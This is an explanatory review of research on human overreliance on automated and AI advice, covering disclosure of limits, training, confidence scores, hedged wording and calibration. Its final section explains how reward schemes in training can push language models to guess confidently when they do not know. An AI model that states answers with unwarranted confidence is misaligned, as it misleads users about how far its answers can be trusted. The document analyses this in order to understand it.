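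The third experiment is the most relevant to perceived limits, because some participants could see that the AI was often wrong. Of 450 people, 238 were told after each question whether their answer was right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct one. They rejected 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92 per cent compared with 88, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still followed most of the wrong answers, and when the AI was wrong they got 46 per cent of the questions right, compared with 64 per cent on a question they answered without it. The same people received both the feedback and the money, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

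### When "I don't know" disappears

An operator who doubts both the system and their own knowledge can decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines how AI affects this choice. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline. The researchers chose the questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Three newer models often answered them correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one.

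In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. In later ones, they saw wrong answers the model had given earlier. The advice appeared automatically in the fourth study, but participants had to ask for it in the others. "Stakes" in the table means people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Study | People | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
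|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no stakes | 812 in all | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, stakes | | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 843 in all | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, stakes | | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes | 853 in all | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, stakes | | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the second study, people with nothing at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Since correct answers fell with AI, some people who would have answered correctly by themselves must have given the AI's wrong answer instead.

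In the third study, with stakes and no AI, people got 27 per cent of answers right and 32 per cent wrong, which works out to a loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. With AI, they got 16 per cent right and 76 per cent wrong, a loss of about 36 cents. Stakes did lead people to ask for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and to decline a little more.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the fall in refusals, because the advice was usually wrong. The tool was indeed unreliable, but the participants did not know that, and someone whose experience with chatbots had mostly been good could reasonably have expected a right answer. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who know a limit and ignore it. They show how readily people overlook their own ignorance when they are given an answer they have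 no particular reason to doubt. The researchers also leave open whether refusals would fall as much if the AI were usually right, in which case the fall would mostly be an improvement.

### What stops people acting on a limit

The same behaviour, following a system into an error, can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Inattention is the simplest problem. A driver who has stopped watching must first work out what is happening, and as *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* points out, an unexpected failure may not leave enough time. In the second experiment, on a test track, reminders kept all 16 drivers from looking away for more than eight seconds, but almost a third still crashed because the reminders hadn't changed what they expected the car to do.

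Workload affects attention indirectly. The volunteers in the 1993 simulation watched the gauges well when they had nothing else to do, so reducing the number of tasks would have been more useful than training them to recognise failures. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* likewise lists overload, complexity and fatigue as conditions that worsen complacency.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, which involved 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per question reduced accuracy without AI from 47 to 33 per cent. But people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers about equally often with the limit (72 per cent) and without it (75 per cent). Time pressure did increase surrender in the combined analysis of all three experiments, but that analysis compares surrender with cases in which people rejected a wrong answer and then found the right one. With the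 time limit, fewer people did both, and more rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one. Time pressure seems to have reduced people's ability to correct a wrong answer more than their willingness to doubt it.

Low self-confidence has the same effect here as in the plant. Participants who rated their confidence in their film answers at 30 out of 100 had little basis for rejecting the AI's suggestion. Telling them that the AI was unreliable might have led more of them to decline, but they still would not have known the colour of the uniform.

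The effort of checking may also affect reliance. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoyed demanding thinking or did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to adopt wrong answers, while those who trusted AI more were more likely to. Money also made a difference in the film experiments. In the third study, financial stakes raised the share of correct answers from 11 to 16 per cent among people with AI, but had no measurable effect on people without it. Payment doesn't supply knowledge, so some participants had probably been following the AI when they could have done better by other means. Nobody recorded whether they thought harder or looked the answers up. If effort is the obstacle, making checks easier may help. Some designs require people to form their own judgement before they see the advice.

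### When little monitoring is reasonable

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring that falls below a normative rate and leads to performance failures. It notes that researchers have often measured complacency only by missed or late detections. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that an operator who looks as often as is sensible will still miss some failures.

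How often is sensible depends on the costs. Suppose that each look costs c, failures occur at a rate of r per hour, and an unnoticed failure costs k for every hour until somebody sees it. An operator who looks every h hours pays c/h per hour for looking. A failure goes unnoticed for h/2 hours on average, which adds rkh/2 per hour. The total is lowest when

h = √(2c / rk).

If a check takes one minute, failures occur once in 1,000 hours, and an unnoticed failure wastes 20 minutes of work per hour, the best interval between checks is 10 hours. An operator who checks at this ideal interval would miss a failure planted in a two-hour experimental session at least four times out of five. If failures were ten times as common, the best interval would be about three hours. The best interval grows with the square root of the average time between failures, so a system that becomes ten times more reliable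 should still be checked about a third as often as before.

This defence works better for some cases than for others. The officers on the Royal Majesty already plotted a position every hour, so using Loran-C instead of GPS would have taken little extra effort. The drivers on the test track were mostly watching the road already, so saving the effort of looking cannot explain why they failed to brake. Even an operator who follows the rule perfectly will look too rarely if they underestimate r.

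Shaw and Nave say that surrender to AI answers is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the system is better than the person. Their results partly support this. In the first experiment, participants with AI got about 51 per cent of the questions right overall, compared with 46 per cent for those without it, even though half of the AI's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, the AI did not help people who received payment and feedback, who got 63 per cent right with it and 64 per cent without it.

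These averages leave out harms that appear later. An operator who accepts an answer without checking it saves effort now, but may be less able to check the next one. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors' unaided diagnoses became worse after they repeatedly deferred to AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less mathematics when they used generative AI, and interprets the pattern as cognitive surrender on a large scale. In software development, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) accepts that offloading can be rational and that surrender can be deliberate, but warns that a team may not notice how much understanding of its own system it has lost.

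## Explaining limits before use

Classroom training covered the exact limit that drivers then met on the Volvo test track, but 16 of the 60 still hit the obstacle. Other attempts to explain limits in advance have worked better. Researchers have tried giving people a reason for a system's errors, an error rate, a list of situations it can't handle, or a demonstration of it failing. These affect trust and behaviour in different ways.

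### A reason for the errors

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid helped them decide. Across three studies, students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

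A true explanation of an aid's errors can mislead. Suppose a student is right about 80 per cent of the slides when working alone, and hears that the aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a person. That could be true whether the aid is right 90 per cent of the time or 70 per cent. Compared with working alone, following the aid on every slide would gain the student ten correct answers per 100 in the first case and lose ten in the second. After hearing the explanation, the student would find each error less alarming but still not know how many to expect. The explanation would improve the student's decisions if the student could see which slides had confusing shadows and doubted the aid's answers on those.

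### An error rate

Knowing how often an aid is wrong helps most when its output is ambiguous. Some armies have developed devices that send a signal to a target and wait for friendly equipment to answer. If nothing answers, the target may be an enemy, or a friend whose equipment is broken. If half of all targets are friendly, enemies never answer, and 10 per cent of friends fail to answer, a silent target is friendly 9 per cent of the time (0.05 / 0.55). If half of the friends fail to answer, the figure is 33 per cent (0.25 / 0.75). A soldier who doesn't know the failure rate can't tell these situations apart.

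In 2009, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an automated aid is. They varied the aid's reliability in a simulated identification task with 24 participants and told half of them what it was. Those participants adjusted more appropriately how readily they treated a target as hostile. By contrast, when Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system in 1994, it had little effect on their willingness to take the system's advice. One possible reason for the difference is that the identification task consisted of a single repeated decision, for which participants needed to know little more than the aid's error rate.

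An accuracy rate measured in testing is an average over the test conditions, so a radiologist who knows an X-ray aid's overall accuracy still doesn't know where it fails.

### Drivers given different descriptions of the same car

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to stay a safe distance behind the car in front. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how the information drivers first receive about the system affects what they later think of it. The doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* describes the experiment in detail.

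In a simulator, 51 drivers covered the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times within six weeks. They all used the same system, but each read one of three descriptions of it. They could also work on an unrelated visual task as they drove. The researchers treated a drop in work on this task as a sign that a driver expected trouble.

| Description | Trust over the three drives | Awareness of limits |
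|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers did less of the visual task when a limit was likely to matter |
| Idealised, with the problems left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers did less of the task only after meeting the problem once |
| Incorrect, with added problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose | Awareness of the added problems had already faded by the second drive |

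The same failures therefore damaged trust only when drivers did not expect them. The results for the visual task are more useful than those for trust, because they show that drivers changed their behaviour in the right situations. Drivers given the idealised description eventually learned to do this too, but only by meeting each problem unprepared. Learning this way is safe in a simulator but could be very dangerous on a motorway.

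The thesis concludes that more information is better in the long run, since warnings about problems that never occurred lowered trust only at first. This conclusion seems too optimistic for rare failures. Drivers forgot the invented problems because nothing on the road reminded them, and they could forget a real problem that occurs once in several years for the same reason.

A second study in the thesis found such forgetting in ordinary traffic. Fifteen drivers with no experience of adaptive cruise control read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. They tended to forget the limits they did not encounter, even though the manual had described them correctly.

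Trust, acceptance and learning in this study followed the power law of learning, in which each further session adds less than the one before. All three levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. The thesis therefore recommends giving drivers most of the help during the first drive and reminding them of the limits periodically afterwards. The road study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the learning was due to the manual.

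Forgetting may also help explain the crashes on the Volvo test track, where drivers usually had a delay and a smooth drive between the training and the one situation in which they needed it. In the simulator, the problems mentioned in the correct description did occur, so the drivers' experience kept confirming what they had read. The outcomes also differ, since putting aside a visual task because trouble seems likely is easier than taking control within three seconds.

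In an emergency, drivers' knowledge of a system may matter more than their trust in it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied how 26 drivers reacted when the system failed. Among those who already used cruise control, understanding of the system influenced their reaction, but trust had no detectable effect. With so few drivers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

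### Seeing a failure during training

Operators may remember an automated aid's limits better when they see them demonstrated than when they only hear them described. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid. The aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. In training, some participants experienced the aid missing faults, while the others only heard that failures might occur.

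People who had experienced misses monitored the alarm function more carefully afterwards and were less likely to overlook a fault because the aid had not reported it (an omission error). But they were no more careful with the diagnoses, and they acted on wrong advice (a commission error) about as often as the others.

The demonstration seems to have taught participants only about the kind of failure it showed. They learned that a silent alarm could hide a fault, but nothing in the training suggested that the aid might report a real fault and name the wrong cause. In the pasteurisation plant, distrust of one function of a component had spread to another. Relying on this in training would be unwise, so an aid that can fail in three ways probably needs a demonstration of each.

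The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That may be right, but the fall in omission errors shows that training can reduce some of the bias's effects.

Demonstrations can also mislead trainees about how often an automated system fails, because training has to show failures more often than they really happen. Suppose an alarm misses one fault in 1,000, but a trainee sees it miss two out of 20. A trainee who took that rate literally would expect 100 times too many misses and, by the square-root rule for monitoring given earlier, would check ten times as often as necessary. Instructors can avoid this by giving the true rate along with the demonstration.

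The effect of a demonstration probably fades as well. In the simplified version of Lebiere and colleagues' memory model given earlier, a case's weight falls to a tenth of its original value after 100 trials, while the operator keeps seeing new successes. Refresher training that shows new failures would counteract this.

### Five introductions to a skin-cancer aid

The experiments on drivers and control rooms were small, and their participants used fairly simple automation. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, ran a much larger one in October 2025, with 418 people in the UK and an AI system trained to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI, meaning systems that show something of how they reach a result.)

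Each participant judged 15 of the system's predictions. Every case included an image of the skin, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a score for how closely the image resembled the system's training data, and a coloured map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. Participants used sliders to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy across their 15 cases could earn a bonus of £1.50.

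All participants first learned how people look for signs of skin cancer, how the display worked and how accurate the system was overall. The researchers then gave each of them one of five introductions.

| Introduction | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two predictions in which the system was confident |
| Negative examples | Two predictions in which it was not |
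| Full disclosure | One of each |
| Limitation | One of each, and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction |

The researchers expected the limitation group's trust to be the best calibrated. The group had understood the introduction, averaging 3.99 out of 5 on two questions that tested this, compared with 3.40 for the others. Yet its members trusted the predictions more than the low-information group did, with average trust of about 73 out of 100 compared with 67, and their accuracy estimates were about 6 points higher. Both differences remained after the researchers controlled for participants' knowledge of AI and skin cancer, general tendency to trust AI, familiarity with similar systems and time spent on the study.

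The limitation itself may not have caused the difference, because the limitation group had also seen two examples and the low-information group had seen none. The fairest comparison is with the full-disclosure group, which received the same kind of examples without the demonstration. The limitation group's ratings were only two or three points higher than that group's, which could easily be due to chance. More information of any kind may have made the system seem more trustworthy. The result also resembles a 2003 finding by Dzindolet and colleagues that students relied on an aid more when they knew why it might err.

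Participants also completed the Trust in AI Scale, a questionnaire about the system as a whole, before and after the task. The limitation group again scored higher than the low-information group after the task, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the same background factors. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire may be less sensitive to introductions than ratings of individual cases are.

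#### Whether more trust was better trust

To measure calibration, the researchers compared the ratings with six measures of the system's performance. One was its overall accuracy. Others described the 15 cases a participant had seen, including the share of predictions that were right (accuracy), the share of melanoma predictions that were right (precision) and the share of actual melanomas the system had identified (recall). The limitation and low-information groups differed on three of the six comparisons for trust in individual cases and on four for accuracy estimates.

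A rise in average trust from 67 to 73 would be an improvement if the system's performance were 90, but not if it were 60. Ventura and colleagues describe the differences as inconsistent, and say that whether disclosing a limitation helps may depend on how researchers measure the effect.

Average ratings in all five groups were close to the average accuracy in the cases participants had seen. Ventura and colleagues warn that this match may be a coincidence. Even if it is not, an average would not show resolution.

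#### The influence of the cases

Participants saw one of five sets of cases. Each set included a high-confidence prediction that was right, another that was wrong, and some cases in which the scores conflicted with the map. The researchers found that the set of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions was calibrated, while the introduction explained only about 3 per cent. They conclude that the examples people see during use matter more than what they are told beforehand.

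That comparison probably exaggerates the influence of the cases. Suppose every participant rated their trust in every prediction at 70, and the system was right 65 per cent of the time in one set and 85 per cent in another. Trust would be 5 points off in the first set and 15 in the second. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though the cases had not affected anyone's trust. The trust ratings themselves are a better guide. The set of cases explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in these ratings and the introduction another 5.4 per cent, so by this measure the two had roughly equal and fairly small effects.

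Practice did not measurably improve calibration either, but the researchers could not reliably model how calibration changed from case to case, so whether it improved remains unknown. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this trend was no longer significant once the model included the introductions. Participants had little chance to learn because they did not find out which predictions were right. Fifteen such cases are weak evidence of what a dermatologist might learn from hundreds of cases followed by laboratory results.

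The experiment also measured participants' judgements, not their reliance on the system. Nobody had to choose between the system's prediction and their own, or decide whether a mole needed a doctor's attention. A participant might give two predictions the same rating but act on only one of them, because missing a melanoma is worse than an unnecessary appointment. The ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93.

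The limitation the researchers chose was also hard to act on. Participants learned that small changes to an image could alter the prediction, but not which of the 15 images this might affect or what to do about it. Someone photographing their own mole could act on the same information by taking three pictures in different light and distrusting the result if the scores disagreed.

### Model cards, system cards and general notices

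Most people who use AI systems never receive an introduction as thorough as any of these five. AI developers describe their systems' limits mainly in documents. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a short description of a trained model. It covers the intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, and test results, ideally broken down by condition or group of people. A system card describes a whole product, including the safeguards around the model, and AI companies often publish one with a major release. Many chatbots also display a line near the text box saying the system can make mistakes.

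A model card can describe limits specifically enough to act on. It might state that an X-ray aid's accuracy falls from 97 to 62 per cent on images from scanners that were not in its training data. But its readers are often developers and buyers, and the radiologist may see only the finished product. If one company trains the model, another builds it into a product and a hospital writes its own instructions, each has to pass the information on. Ventura and colleagues cite a review of skin-care apps with AI features, which found that the apps had undergone little validation and were inconsistent in what they disclosed about their evidence.

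A general notice reaches everyone but carries much less information. It appears beside every answer, so it gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another. It may correct a newcomer who expects the system to be infallible, but after that it can only lower trust in right and wrong answers alike.

A written statement of a system's limits can help only the people who read it. In the experiments, researchers made sure that participants did. Ventura and colleagues required correct answers to two questions about the task before anyone could continue, and the drivers in the road study read the manual as part of the study. A document's overall effect is roughly its effect on readers multiplied by the share of operators who read it. If a system card prevented 30 per cent of readers' mistakes but only one operator in ten read it, it would prevent about 3 per cent of all mistakes. Download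 figures would show only that somebody had opened the file. To learn whether it changed behaviour, a researcher would have to compare the work of operators who received it with that of operators who did not. Laws that require makers to state a system's limits have the same problem, since a maker can comply by issuing a document that few operators open.

### From a stated limit to an action

A disclosure is most likely to change operators' behaviour if it specifies when the system fails, includes examples of those failures, and explains what to do. For the X-ray aid, "this aid can make mistakes" could become "this aid is often wrong on images from the new scanner", followed by two examples of these errors and an instruction to read those images without the aid.

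The evidence for these features is uneven. The cruise-control experiment supports naming the condition, and Bahner and colleagues' experiment supports showing the failure, though only for the kind of failure shown. The case for stating an action rests more on reasoning than on experiments. The Volvo training told drivers to brake or steer around objects, so an instruction alone is clearly not enough. None of these studies varied the three features separately.

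The operator must also be able to recognise the condition when it occurs. For a radiologist who would otherwise always follow the X-ray aid, a disclosure could raise accuracy from 90 to at most 93.6 per cent. A radiologist who recognises only half of the unfamiliar images reaches 91.8 per cent:

0.776 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.62 = 0.918.

If the same radiologist also mistakes one familiar image in ten for an unfamiliar one, accuracy drops to 90.4 per cent, because the radiologist is right on only 80 per cent of those images, while the aid is right on 97 per cent. If the radiologist makes this mistake on a little over one familiar image in eight, the disclosure no longer improves accuracy. "Images from the new scanner" is therefore a better description than "unusual images", provided that it covers most of the cases where the aid fails. A radiologist can identify the scanner without judging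 how unusual an image looks.

On the Royal Majesty, a useful instruction would have been to take the autopilot off GPS steering whenever the receiver showed the letters DR. The officers knew what the letters meant, but they could have followed the instruction only if they had noticed them.

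## Showing uncertainty case by case

The letters DR appeared on the Royal Majesty's receiver only when the position was an estimate. A signal attached to each output can point out the bad cases, which operators relying on a manual or a training session have to recognise for themselves. This works only if the system detects when it is likely to be wrong and the operator notices the signal.

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to an output, such as a probability of 70 per cent that a mole is a melanoma. Some also measure how closely a case resembles their training data. A language model can express uncertainty in words, such as "I'm not sure, but" at the start of an answer. Any system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low, but then the operator can't see the answer or how close the system came to giving it.

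Resemblance to the training data matters because a confidence score can be high even when a case is completely unfamiliar. An aid that chooses between "melanoma" and "harmless mole" has to divide 100 per cent between the two, so it may give one of them 95 per cent even when the photograph shows a coffee stain. One remedy is to convert every image into a list of numbers and measure how far a new image's list is from the nearest ones in the training data. The stain's list would probably be far from all of them. Participants in Ventura and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment saw a resemblance score next to the melanoma score. Resemblance scores can also mislead, since a mole photographed in odd light may look unlike the training data and still be easy to classify, while an ordinary-looking one may be a rare cancer.

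### Calibrating the system's own confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the outputs that score 70 per cent are right, about 90 per cent of those that score 90 per cent are right, and so on. To test this, researchers run the system on questions with known answers and group its answers by score. They then compare each group's average score with the share of its answers that were right. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 answers from an imaginary system.

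| Score | Answers | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 10 | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| 10–20% | 10 | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| 20–30% | 20 | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| 30–40% | 20 | 35% | 40% | 5 |
| 40–50% | 40 | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| 50–60% | 50 | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 55% | 10 |
| 70–80% | 150 | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 70% | 15 |
| 90–100% | 400 | 95% | 85% | 10 |

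The expected calibration error, which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use for language models, reduces such a table to one number. It averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average scoreₘ − share rightₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. The top bin contributes 400/1,000 × 10, or 4 points, and the ten bins add up to 11.1 points. Most of this is overconfidence, since the average score is 78.7 per cent and only 68.8 per cent of the answers are right.

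An operator can use these scores sensibly and still be misled. If a check takes one minute and catches every error, and an uncaught error wastes five minutes, checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 20 per cent. So the operator checks the 400 answers that score below 80 per cent and accepts the other 600. If the scores were calibrated, about 50 of those 600 would be wrong, and checks and errors together would take 650 minutes. In fact 120 are wrong, and the total is 1,000 minutes. The scores therefore saved no time, because checking every answer would have taken just as long.

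These scores at least rank the answers correctly, so a developer could fix them by replacing each one with the measured accuracy of its bin. A score of 85 per cent would become 70 per cent, so the operator would check that bin as well, and the total would fall to 900 minutes. But this would work only for cases like those in the test.

A score can be well calibrated and still not help the operator decide which answers to check. For example, the imaginary system would have a calibration error of zero if it gave every answer a score of 68.8 per cent. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

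### Pilots with a changing confidence display

Some of the best evidence for showing operators a system's confidence comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half received continually updated information about its confidence. Slides published by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, describe the display as showing the current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

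Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not work. A low or falling confidence level may have led them to treat the aid's advice as provisional and watch how the aircraft behaved. The aircraft's behavior gave them evidence independent of the aid while they still had time to use it.

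The experiment was small, with 15 pilots in each group. But it tested professionals and measured stalls as well as trust, so it is more informative about real operation than most later studies of AI advice.

### When better-matched trust doesn't improve decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) shows that operators can respond correctly to a good confidence score and gain nothing from it. In the experiment, 72 online workers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more. For each one, the worker made a prediction, saw information from an AI model, and then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Some workers had to choose without seeing what the model had predicted.

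Half of the workers saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated. They also picked cases evenly across the confidence range of 50 to 100 per cent, so that many would be uncertain.

Workers who saw the model's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. When confidence was below 60 per cent, they seemed to choose the prediction slightly less often than workers without scores. Workers without scores relied on the model to about the same degree at every confidence level. Displaying the scores therefore improved the resolution of trust, as intended, but did not measurably change final accuracy.

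Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that the cases that were hard for the model were often hard for people too. Workers were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. In the uncertain cases, workers who rejected the model's prediction had no better one of their own. In the confident cases, they mostly agreed with the model already, so there was little room for improvement.

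The earlier X-ray example shows the same effect. The experienced radiologist gains by taking over in the unfamiliar cases, where the aid is right only 62 per cent of the time. A trainee who is right 60 per cent of the time should accept the aid's reading in every case, even with a perfect warning about unfamiliar images. If the trainee decided alone when warned, accuracy would fall from 90 to 89.6 per cent. The warning would be valuable, though, if it prompted the trainee to ask the experienced radiologist.

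The experiment had nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could also have missed a modest improvement. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that confidence scores can raise accuracy in other settings, when people classify the sentiment of texts or answer questions.

### Hedged wording

Language models usually express uncertainty in words, and small differences in wording can matter a good deal. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper on language models' reluctance to express uncertainty, lists how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives these rates, among others:

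| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People clearly distinguish doubt from certainty. But the rates for "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ by 32 points, even though the phrases mean much the same in ordinary speech. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so smaller differences may be due to chance. A developer who wants to convey a 75 per cent probability can't assume that readers will interpret a phrase that way.

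In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in a larger experiment, with 404 participants. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including the internet. Most also saw responses from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real responses Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. The responses were right for four questions and wrong for the other four. In two of the groups, half the responses began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

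| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, while the effects of general hedges were too small to rule out chance. People without the AI were the most accurate. About 93 per cent of their answers drew on their own internet searches, compared with 19 per cent in the group that saw AI responses without hedges.

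The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34 per cent of the hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others. Searching was worthwhile because the AI was right only half of the time. Random hedges from a system that was right 95 per cent of the time would mostly waste people's effort.

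When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group answered correctly 52.0 per cent of the time if its response was hedged and 43.6 per cent if it was not. Even the lower figure was above the 33.0 per cent in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful in general, although this comparison comes from an exploratory analysis. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92.2 to 89.2 per cent.

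Participants also had different ideas about why the system hedged. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had trouble answering the particular question, which is a good reason to check. A few thought it hedged to avoid liability, "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Someone who reads a hedge that way has no reason to treat one answer differently from another.

### What readers infer from an answer

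A language model may have a fairly good internal estimate of whether its answer is right without giving the reader any sign of it. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, which researchers can read directly. Steyvers and colleagues compared these probabilities with the confidence of people who saw only the model's answer and explanation. For short factual answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

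Across six experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o mini, models released between 2022 and 2024. The table gives the AUC for answers with the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

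Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

The choice of questions probably enlarged both gaps. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. A reader used to better results from chatbots would expect too much. A wide spread of confidence also makes it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's score. Still, the selection is unlikely to explain all of the gap in discrimination, because that gap is so large.

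Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging whether answers were correct. In half of the experiments, the researchers varied how long an explanation was and how sure it sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. Readers were most confident in long explanations, less confident in short ones, and least confident in answers without an explanation. However, their average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without one, a difference too small to favour either.

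References can mislead in the same way. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that users tend to trust answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, and that trust usually falls once somebody checks the references and finds them inaccurate. A participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. Length, fluency and references may be reasonable clues to how much care a human writer took, but they are much weaker clues with a language model, which can easily produce all three whether or not the answer is right.

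Matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence might close part of the gap. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which an unsure explanation happened to accompany low model confidence, a somewhat sure one medium confidence, and a sure one high confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

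However, their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answer was right 39 per cent of the time. Like the workers who predicted incomes, they had no better source to turn to. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, which may be why even random hedges helped them.

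### Why training can make a model sound too sure

Developers commonly train language models by rewarding some answers over others, and the way they award points can favour confident guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Declining never earns anything, so training will favour the guess. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing pays only when the probability of being right, p, satisfies

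p > k / (1 + k).

With a penalty of one point the threshold is 50 per cent, and with a penalty of four points it is 80 per cent.

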